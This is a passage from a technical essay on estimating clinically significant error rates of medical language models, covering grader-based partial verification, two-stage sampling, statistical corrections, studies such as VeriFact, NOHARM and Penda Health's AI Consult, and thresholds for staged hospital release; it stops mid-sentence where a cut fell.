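Clinicians can check only a small share of what a widely used model writes. In one of the largest reviews, reported in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 short statements from hospital summaries. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so each label took about 2.4 minutes on average. At that rate, one clinician would need about 400 hours to check one statement from each of 10,000 summaries.

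Evaluators often let an automated grader mark all the outputs and ask experts to check only the ones it flags. This partial verification removes false alarms and lets experts sort the confirmed errors by severity. But errors that the grader passes never reach an expert, so they count as correct answers. For example, if experts confirm that all 30 answers a grader flagged are wrong, their review still doesn't show whether the model made 30 errors or 300.

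### The Finnish breast cancer study

In the Finnish record study, Saukkoriipi and colleagues used a simple matching program as the grader. They told the models to reply with only the final answer, and the program passed a reply if it contained the reference answer and none of the wrong options. The program had special rules for cases where one label contains another, as the lymph node stage N1a contains N1.

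The program flagged 78 of the most accurate model's 1,664 answers about 183 patients. An oncologist who had specialised in breast cancer for six years reviewed the 78 in random order, with access to the patient's record but not the reference answer. The oncologist judged 15 correct, 15 insignificantly wrong and 48 (2.9% of all answers) significantly wrong.

For the second wording of each question, the team switched off the model's random choice of words, so any change in the answer came from the new wording. In 38 pairs, the program passed one answer and failed the other. The oncologist found no error in three of these pairs and removed them. Each of the other 35 paired a correct answer with an error, which was insignificant in 19 pairs and clinically significant in 16. Asking each question in two wordings can expose such errors, but it would not have replaced the expert. The published accuracy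 and consistency figures imply that the second wording changed the answer for at most 17 of the 78 flagged answers. At least 31 of the 48 significant errors therefore came with the same answer to both wordings, and a hospital that relied on disagreement between answers to detect errors would have missed them.

### What the 2.9% leaves out

Of the 1,586 answers that the program passed, the oncologist reviewed only those where the second wording produced a conflicting answer, about 28 according to the published figures. The oncologist seems to have found them all correct, but they are too few and too unusual to represent the rest.

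If 1% of the passed answers had a clinically significant error, there would be about 16 more errors and the rate would be 3.8%. If 3% did, the rate would roughly double.

Errors among the answers the program passed are probably uncommon in this study. A one-word answer marked as matching the reference is wrong only if the reference is wrong or the program misread the reply. The team kept only reference answers that the oncologist had given twice, two months apart. This removes careless slips but not misreadings the oncologist would repeat, and the same oncologist later judged the flagged answers. The 2.9% is therefore likely to be close to the true rate for the questions the team kept, but this is an inference from the design. If a second oncologist had checked 300 of the passed answers and found no significant errors, the team could have said that passed answers added at most about one percentage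 point to the error rate.

The 242 items the team dropped because the oncologist's two labels differed are a larger concern, since the model may do worse on them too. If it had made significant errors on 10% of them, the rate across all the questions would have been 3.8%, and at 20% it would have been 5.1%. A second oncologist could have settled many of these items and kept them in the test.

Partial verification is riskier for summaries and letters than for one-word answers. No single reference answer covers every error a summary or letter might contain, so a grader can pass a bad one in many more ways.

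### Checking a sample of the answers that passed

The remedy is a two-stage design, in which experts review the flagged answers and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The supervisors in the Harvard Medical Practice Study did something similar when they rescreened 1% of the records.

Suppose a grader flags 800 of 10,000 answers. Experts review 400 of the flagged answers and find 200 clinically significant errors. They also review 500 of the 9,200 unflagged answers and find 5. Scaling each result up to its group gives:

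flagged: 800 × (200 ÷ 400) = 400 errors

unflagged: 9,200 × (5 ÷ 500) = 92 errors

rate: (400 + 92) ÷ 10,000 = 4.9%

Counting only the errors in flagged answers would have given an overall error rate of 4.0%. Only 1% of the unflagged answers contained an error, but there were so many of these answers that they accounted for nearly a fifth of all errors.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the five errors found in the unflagged sample. Each one represents about 18 errors among all the unflagged answers, while each error in the flagged sample represents two. A sixth error in the unflagged sample would have raised the estimated rate by 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for one more error in the flagged sample. With 5 errors in 500, the total number of errors among the unflagged answers could plausibly be between about 30 and 210.

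The margin of error for the overall rate is about 0.83 points either way. With another 400 reviews, the team could reduce it to 0.63 points by reading more unflagged answers, but only to 0.78 by reading the rest of the flagged ones. Teams may be reluctant to review more unflagged answers, because experts would read about 100 correct answers for every error they found.

The grader is still worth having. Without it, expert review of 900 answers chosen at random from the whole set would have given a margin of about 1.35 points.

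The experts should read the flagged and unflagged answers in random order, without knowing which are which, because each error they miss in an unflagged answer lowers the estimated number of errors by 18.

### Correcting the grader's own rate

A team that already knows how often its grader makes mistakes can correct the grader's estimate of the error rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for language models that grade other models.

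The formula needs the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of correct answers it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

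apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 flags 5% of answers. If its specificity is 0.98, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.68, or 4.4%. Small changes in specificity make a large difference:

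| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 5.8% |
| 0.98 | 4.4% |
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.94 | −1.6% |

At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms alone would account for the 5% of answers flagged, so the corrected error rate would be zero. At 0.94, the formula gives a negative rate. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 0.98, raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers the corrected rate only from 5.2% to 3.8%.

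*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a grader that does little better than guessing. When errors are rare, the correction can fail even with a much better grader. In the example, the denominator falls only from 0.68 to 0.65, but the numerator is close to zero because the false-alarm rate is close to the apparent rate.

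A team therefore needs a precise estimate of the specificity. If experts confirm that 200 answers are correct and the grader flags 4 of them, the estimated specificity is 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.99. The corrected error rate could then be between 0% and 6.1%. With 2,000 correct answers and 40 false alarms, the range narrows to 3.4% to 5.2%. But experts who had read about 2,000 answers could have estimated the error rate with about the same precision by counting the errors themselves.

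The correction saves work only if the team can reuse its estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is possible in principle if both stay the same for every model the grader marks. That is a risky assumption for a new model. If the new model's errors are subtler than the old model's, the grader will probably miss more of them, and correcting with the old sensitivity will make the new model look safer than it is.

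### Combining many machine grades with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' own count and uses the grader only to adjust it. Experts mark a random sample that the grader has also marked, and the grader marks a much larger set alone. The version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* is:

estimate = expert rate in the sample + weight × (grader's rate in the large set − grader's rate in the sample)

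Suppose the grader flags 8% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 70, or 7%, and experts find clinically significant errors in 45, or 4.5%. The sample seems to have slightly fewer errors than usual, since the grader flagged less of it. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is:

4.5% + 0.5 × (8% − 7%) = 5.0%

The grader's false alarms largely cancel out because they appear in both of its rates. The team does not have to estimate the grader's sensitivity or specificity, but the expert sample must be random and include answers that the grader passed.

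The method chooses the weight that gives the most precise estimate, and a good grader gets a higher weight than a poor one. Suppose half of the flagged answers and 1% of the others are wrong, as in the two-stage example. The 1,000 answers reviewed by experts would alone give a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. A weight of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.1, but a weight of 1 would increase it to 1.5, which is worse than not using the grader at all.

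*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related method that replaces each machine grade with the experts' average verdict on answers that received that grade. If 36 of the 70 flagged answers and 9 of the 930 unflagged ones were wrong, each flagged answer in the large set would count as 0.51 of an error and each unflagged answer as 0.01. The estimate is again 5.0%. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-stage design, but the two-stage design lets the team choose how many answers to review from each group.

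The two-stage design is usually better for rare errors, because most answers in a random sample of 1,000 will be unflagged, even when it would be more useful to review more of the flagged ones. Prediction-powered inference is convenient when experts have already marked a random sample and the team adds a grader later.

### MedVAL

Whichever method a team uses, it works better when the grader can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a way to train such graders without physicians' labels. One language model wrote medical texts, along with versions containing deliberate errors of a set severity. A model then graded the texts, and the researchers trained the graders on the examples where the grade matched the intended severity.

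The team tested the graders on the 840 texts of MedVAL-Bench, which include answers to medication questions, radiology summaries and Spanish translations of hospital notes. Physicians had rated each text on a four-level risk scale, and the top two levels counted as unsafe. Training raised the graders' average accuracy in classifying texts as safe or unsafe from 71% to 81%. On the 90 texts that several physicians had rated, GPT-4o performed about as well as a single physician, within a margin of five points.

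However, the test set was very different from ordinary use. The team asked for each of the four risk levels equally often so that the graders would face a full range of errors. The published results imply that about 56% of the texts were unsafe. The table shows the expected results if only 3% were unsafe and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with physicians in the test | Agreement if 3% are unsafe | Unsafe texts missed, out of 30 |
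|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 8.6% | 96.0% | 47% | 93% | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 91.9% | 56.0% | 76% | 57% | 2 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 86.1% | 85% | 86% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, trained | 79.2% | 90.6% | 84% | 90% | 6 |

When errors are rare, the grader that misses 27 of 30 unsafe texts has the highest agreement of the four. A program that passed every text would have even higher agreement, at 97%. Agreement in ordinary use is therefore a very poor way to choose a grader.

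The other columns are more useful. Among 1,000 texts with 30 unsafe ones, the trained GPT-4o would flag about 115, 24 of them correctly. Its raw rate of 11.5% would be almost four times the true rate of 3%, but experts could check all 115 flagged texts and a sample of the rest. The trained Llama model would miss fewer unsafe texts but flag about 450, so it would save the experts much less work. Stronger graders are now available, but a team would have to calculate the same figures for them.

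### VeriFact

VeriFact checks a summary against the patient's record. It splits the text into short statements, searches the record for relevant facts, and has a language model label each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one example, according to the summary, doctors had given a patient a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The record showed they had done it for a procedure, so VeriFact labeled the statement "not supported".

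Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 intensive care patients, each with one summary written by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label was used. If all three chose different labels, two more clinicians labelled the statement, and the group discussed any that remained unresolved. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070 statements.

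In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the final labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives 93.2% for the journal version. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

That conclusion does not follow, because one percentage measures VeriFact's agreement with a majority verdict, while the other measures agreement between two clinicians, either of whom could be wrong. If pairs of clinicians agree 88.5% of the time and three-way splits are rare, one of the three disagrees with the other two on about 17% of statements. On average, then, each clinician disagrees with the majority on about 6% of statements and agrees on about 94%, slightly more than VeriFact. This comparison favours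 the clinicians somewhat, since each one's vote helps to form the majority. A fair test would measure how often VeriFact and an additional clinician each agree with the same panel's majority.

Agreement between clinicians was also much lower, at 34%, on statements from model summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", which are the statements that matter most for an error rate. Selecting statements this way lowers agreement, since a single dissenting vote is enough to include one. But 34% is about what results if one clinician usually disagrees with the other two, so the reference labels for unsupported statements are uncertain.

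VeriFact also cannot find omissions, because it checks only what the text contains. The model's summaries had a median of 164 words, compared with 334 for the clinicians', so they may have left out a good deal. VeriFact's labels do not distinguish a trivial unsupported detail from a clinically significant one.

### Whether high agreement shows that a grader finds rare errors

Some validation studies report agreement between automated graders and clinicians well above 90%. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested models on 301 questions that clinicians had written about patient records at Stanford. GPT-4o mini graded the models' answers against clinicians' reference answers. Three physicians then independently marked 79 of the models' answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 96.2%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.911.

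This is good evidence that the grader worked for Basu's purpose of comparing easier questions with harder ones, but weak evidence about rare errors. The models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, and Basu chose the 79 answers to include a balance of correct answers, omissions, hallucinations and reasoning errors. The published kappa implies that only about 25 of the 79 were correct, which is too few to measure the false-alarm rate to within the point or two that the Rogan-Gladen correction would require. Agreement was also lower for omissions (83%) and hallucinations (73%).

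Agreement also depended on which physician the grader was compared with. In a separate check of 100 answers, the grader had a kappa of 0.957 with a strict physician, who accepted 13% of the answers, and 0.572 with a lenient one, who accepted 26%. Using a different grader changed the measured accuracy. On the 42 questions that needed three steps of reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy was 23.8% when graded by GPT-4o mini and 14.3% when graded by Claude Haiku 4.5.

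*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test in its study of software that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries. GPT-5 labelled each sentence as supported or hallucinated, and two clinicians independently labelled a sample. In 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the first clinician marked 32 of 465 sentences as hallucinated.

| Compared with the first clinician | Overall agreement | Hallucinated sentences found, out of 32 | False alarms |
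|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 16 | 6 |
| Second clinician | 97.4% | 24 | 4 |
| A program that flags nothing | 93.1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 agreed with the clinician on more than 95% of sentences but missed half of the hallucinated ones, so high overall agreement does not show that a grader finds rare errors. The second clinician's agreement was only two percentage points higher, yet that clinician found three-quarters of the hallucinated sentences.

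The clinicians' labels can also be wrong. In 16 summaries of hospital stays, the first clinician marked 12 hallucinated sentences. GPT-5 found six of them and the second clinician only four. Some of the grader's apparent misses may therefore be sentences on which experts would disagree.

A team can catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Bedi and colleagues had a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, score how well the source supported each sentence. They set the thresholds for flagging a sentence so that few summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. The software flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences that the clinicians had marked, counting each clinician's labels separately. To do so, it flagged between 8% and 24% of all sentences, depending on the type of summary. Most of the summaries in this check were also used to set the thresholds, so the software might do less well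 on new ones.

Adding a second grader may help less than expected if both graders miss the same errors. GPT-5 mini gave its highest score for support to 7 of the 19 hallucinated sentences that GPT-5 missed in the conversation summaries. A model from another developer might make mistakes that are more independent of GPT-5's, but only expert review of unflagged sentences can confirm this.

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians look for omissions in 75 reviews, about half of them with the help of the software's flags. In the assisted reviews, the flags pointed to 56.7% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves.

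The most useful validation results are the counts of clinically significant errors the grader caught, errors it missed, and false alarms. A team needs about 60 confirmed errors to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points. At an error rate of 3%, experts would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to find that many. A two-stage review avoids this step because experts estimate the missed errors directly from a sample of unflagged answers.

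## Judging whether the rate is acceptable, before and after release

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the model. Suppose a model makes clinically significant errors in 3% of discharge summaries. It could make care safer at a hospital whose doctors make such errors in 5% of theirs, and more dangerous at one whose doctors make them in 1%. If the model would answer questions that nobody answers now, the right comparison may be with getting no advice.

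Reviewers also have to measure the system's errors and clinicians' errors in the same way. The Munich myeloma study, for example, compared its system's errors with how often two experts disagreed, rather than with an expert's error rate.

### Discharge summaries by a model and by physicians

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares the two kinds of summary for 100 randomly selected UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, wrote the narrative part of each summary, and reviewers assessed it alongside the physician's original without knowing which was which.

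Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint of the study that two hospital physicians checked each pair for errors by comparing both texts with the notes from the stay, and a third person merged the duplicates. If they had used the physician's summary as the reference answer, they could not have counted any errors in it.

| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
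| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Errors with potential for permanent harm or worse, per 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |

Reviewers gave the model's and the physicians' summaries similar marks for overall quality (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5), and the average error was about equally harmful in both (1.35 and 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 7). But the model's summaries contained 60% more errors, and reviewers rated their overall potential for harm at 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. A hospital that looked only at quality or harm per error would have missed this difference.

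The most serious errors, six in one set and five in the other, were too few to compare. The model's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the physicians' rate to five times that rate.

The physicians' hallucination count may overstate their mistakes. A physician who has treated a patient may know something that isn't in the notes, and reviewers would count it as unsupported.

The study also compared the model's unedited drafts with finished summaries, but a hospital would normally have a physician edit the draft. To decide whether to adopt the model, the hospital would need to compare edited drafts with summaries physicians wrote from scratch, and record how long each took.

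### NOHARM and the harm of doing nothing

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used both physicians and inaction as comparisons. Their test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists electronically. The team changed incidental details to protect patients' privacy.

The experts rated possible actions instead of finished answers. Eight language models first suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for every case, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each one, giving 12,747 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

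- **7 to 9:** the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- **4 to 6:** the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not take the action, and recommending it is an error of commission.

The most serious errors are omitting an action rated 9 and recommending one rated 1, either of which could cause severe harm. An automated grader matches each model's answer to the list and looks up the ratings.

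The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models and compared them with ten physicians. The models' answers could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. A 2026 revision focuses on 20 notable general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their rates of potential severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

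Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. By this measure, even the worst model would prevent about a third of the severe harm that inaction could cause, and the best would prevent more than 90%.

However, inaction is a weak baseline for these cases, because each patient already had a doctor. The revision therefore includes a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. On a combined score for appropriate and harmful actions, the physicians did better with access to AI than without it, but worse than many of the AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

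Wu and colleagues caution that their figures are not rates of harm in real care. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. However, an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and a majority rule would have produced higher rates.

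### Rating actions once or reading every answer

Rating actions in advance is a lot of work at first, but the team can then grade any number of new models against the same standard without asking the experts again. The experts never see a model's finished answer, so it cannot anchor their ratings. The list of rated actions also makes omissions easy to find, which is useful when omissions are the main source of severe errors.

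However, the list may not include everything a model could recommend. The suggestions came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer systems have overtaken. If a new model recommends a dangerous treatment that none of the eight suggested, the recommendation will match nothing on the list, and the model may lose no marks for it. The list can also miss a false statement about the patient that does not change the recommended actions. It can miss two drugs that are each acceptable but dangerous together, unless an expert has recorded the conflict.

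A clinician who reads the whole answer can catch these problems, but may overlook errors or become stricter over time. The two methods work well together, so a team could grade all the answers against the list, then have clinicians read every recommendation that didn't match any item on it, plus a random sample of complete answers.

### Errors in care at Penda Health

A model's error rate does not show how many errors reach patients, because clinicians may correct a wrong answer or ignore a right one. The best evidence on the difference between the two comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o and checks the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

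Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with colleagues who did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The panel reviewed the care recorded in the notes, not the tool's output.

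In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply roughly these shares of visits with a clinically meaningful error:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

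The tool appears to have helped, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. A comparison with current practice can show that a tool improves care without showing that the care is good.

The error rates are uncertain, since pairs of physicians who rated the same visit had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, like Cohen's) of only 0.22 to 0.29. The difference between the groups is more reliable, because inconsistent marking affects both. However, blinding could not remove the bias caused by differences in note-taking. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes typically had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked the right questions but did not write down the answers would have looked worse to the raters. Some of the improvement,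 especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that depends less on the notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients then compared the two plans, without knowing which was which. The team also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

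Penda's results also show that a tool's effect can change without much change in the model. During the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they resolved alerts compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%.

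### Whether fewer errors meant healthier patients

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Most patients in both groups recovered despite the many errors the raters found, probably because many common illnesses get better anyway.

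Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of quality. Among patients whom raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients are more satisfied when they get the medicines they expect.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial of almost the same tool, followed 9,691 patients in 2025. Experts again rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial would have needed more than 100,000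 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

The trial team also had experts review a sample of 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The experts judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of all the alerts and partly followed it in 57.3%. If they were as likely to follow bad advice as good, they would have fully followed the advice in about 8 of the 42 alerts and partly followed it in another 24.

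Clinicians ignoring good advice was a much more common problem. In 716 of the 1,000 cases, the experts thought that clinicians had made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice. The experts had rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in at least 634 of these cases. Making the tool's output safer would have helped little in those 634.

Hospitals therefore need to measure both kinds of error. Few hospitals could run a trial large enough to detect rare harm to patients, but a review of a few hundred outputs can reveal a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone.

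### Setting a threshold

No regulator appears to have set a maximum rate of clinically significant errors for medical language models. The NHS risk grid comes closest, but it scores hazards and leaves the organisation to estimate how often they will occur. A hospital usually has to set its own threshold, and it should do so before seeing the results.

One way is to start from the errors that reach care now. If clinicians correct some of the model's errors before acting on them, then:

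errors reaching care = model's error rate × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose 2% of a hospital's current summaries contain a clinically significant error when the next doctor reads them. If clinicians correct a third of the model's errors, the model's error rate can be as high as 3% without making things worse, because 3% × 2/3 = 2%. If they correct only 16%, the limit falls to 2.4%. Physicians in simulations often failed to notice AI errors, so the hospital should run a pilot to measure the share clinicians correct, rather than assume they will catch most of them.

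The calculation treats all clinically significant errors as equal, but a hospital might accept a few more minor delays in exchange for fewer fatal drug errors. NOHARM's combined score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With these weights, a model with 10 mild errors and three severe errors gets 82 penalty points, while one with 30 mild errors and one severe error gets only 54, despite making more than twice as many errors.

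A hospital shouldn't simply borrow these weights, though. Wu and colleagues chose them because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because patients or doctors consider one severe error as bad as 24 mild ones. A separate limit for severe errors, with an investigation whenever one occurs, is simpler and easier to defend.

Benefits can justify accepting some risk. A model may produce a summary on the day of discharge that would otherwise arrive a week late, or give advice where no specialist is available. But the hospital also has to weigh drawbacks such as added clinician time. At Penda, the median time clinicians spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. It also matters who benefits. If doctors save time and patients bear the additional errors, the total benefit is a weak justification, unless the saved time goes back into patient care.

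The last step is to allow for chance by checking that the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. If the limit is 3%, a model with 4 errors in 300 outputs would narrowly fail, because its measured rate is 1.3% but its Wilson interval extends to 3.4%. A model with 3 errors would pass, because its interval extends to 2.9%. The hospital also has to correct for errors that reviewers missed, and this correction could easily double the rate.

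### Releasing a model in stages

A hospital can test a model on current patients before clinicians see its output, a method called shadow mode. At Penda, AI Consult ran silently during the visits of clinicians who did not have access to it. It recorded the alerts it would have shown, so researchers could compare them with what the clinicians did on their own. Shadow mode tests the model on current records, including their gaps and delays, but it can't show how clinicians will react to the advice.

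The first stage of a release may be too small to reveal much. Before expanding its tool, Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version. One had too little documentation to judge, and the reviewers found no unsafe advice in the other 99. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Yet in the 2024 safety study at the same network, 7.8% of 1,469 consultations had potentially harmful recommendations.

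Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If 7.8% of the audited cases had contained unsafe advice that the reviewers would recognise, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The cases or the version of the tool may have differed, but the audit's reviewers probably also applied different standards. Penda's own quality team did the audit, and the lowest possible score was for "actively harmful" advice. A count of zero from a small internal review is therefore weak grounds for a wide release.

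Under a pilot that Utah announced with the company Doctronic in January 2026, physicians would review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the AI system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Restarting the count for each class is sensible because a system that handles cholesterol drugs well may fail to identify when a blood pressure drug requires a kidney test.

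But 250 reviews without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, or 2.4% if the physicians caught only half of the errors. At 1.2%, the system would make 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. A review stage like this also needs a rule, set in advance, for how many errors would delay the next stage. Some physician review should continue afterwards, since patients with rare conditions may not appear among the first 250.

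### Reviewing live outputs at Stanford

Once a model is in use, people may ask it to do things nobody tested. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record within the record system. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its first three months of general use, from September 2025, when 1,075 people had completed the training and become users.

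The team took a 10% sample of conversations, which contained 2,387 responses. The 719 summaries among them had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 statements that contradicted the record. Half of the summaries had no more than one such claim. In a pilot with about 150 users, the average had been 2.49. The small drop may reflect different users and questions instead of a better system.

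A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made these judgements by comparing passages of each summary with passages from the record. The results are a useful warning, but they are not a clinician-reviewed rate of clinically significant errors. The model might count a trivial mistake about who wrote a note, or miss the relevant page of the record and mark a true statement as unsupported. Stanford adapted the method from VeriFact, and like VeriFact it does not check for omissions. The published analysis covers only the summaries, which were 30% of the sampled responses. Clinicians could establish the rate of clinically significant errors with a two-stage review that also covers the other responses.

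Users' ratings are a much weaker signal. Only about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Users may rate an output positively because they didn't notice an error, or negatively because they disliked the format. Ratings can still help identify problem areas. For example, 72.6% of ratings for summaries of patients' histories were positive, compared with 95.6% for questions about barriers to discharge.

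Clinicians' edits have similar limits. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a separate tool that emailed draft summaries every morning to the 11 physicians on one unit. A hospital using such a tool can compare each draft with the final summary. But a physician who never opened the email would write a very different summary even if the draft was perfect, and one who copied the draft without reading it would leave every error in place.

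Edits are more useful for deciding which drafts to review. Suppose physicians substantially edit 300 of 1,000 drafts. Reviewers check the original text of 100 of these and 100 of the other 700, and find clinically significant errors in 12 of the first group and 2 of the second. Weighting each group by its share of all drafts gives an error rate of 5.0%. If reviewers had checked only the edited drafts, they would have missed more than a quarter of the drafts with errors.

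### Testing again after a change

An error rate applies to a whole system, so it may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or how the system retrieves records. For each of its seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care, Stanford keeps a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have checked. It reruns each set whenever a developer updates or withdraws the underlying model. The team also periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again, which can reveal a fault in the data even if the model is unchanged.

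Testing two versions on the same cases makes it easier to detect a difference between them. But if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the system does well on those cases, the results will be too optimistic. The test set should therefore include some new cases each time. Shah and colleagues keep their set current by adding cases from clinicians' feedback during ordinary work. These cases come mostly from patients the system has flagged, though, so they can't be used to estimate how many suitable patients it missed.

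Shah and colleagues warn that users may check the output less as they get used to it, and recommend tracking how often they open the source documents. Suppose a model makes errors in 3% of summaries. If the share of errors that clinicians correct falls from a third to a sixth, the share of summaries with uncorrected errors rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed. A threshold justified at release may then be too high.

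### What to disclose

Two checklists published in 2025 cover much of what a study should report. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and applies to medical research with language models generally. CHART has 12 and applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both include items on the model and its version, the prompts, and how researchers evaluated the answers.

To use an error rate, a reader also needs to know how the team defined a clinically significant error, how it chose cases and which ones it excluded, what unit it counted in, and what the raw counts were. The team should describe the reviewers, what they saw, how they settled disagreements, and how many errors they probably missed. If the team used an automated grader, it should report how many of the grader's passed outputs experts checked and what they found.

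Most of this fits into a short statement. For an invented hospital, it might read:

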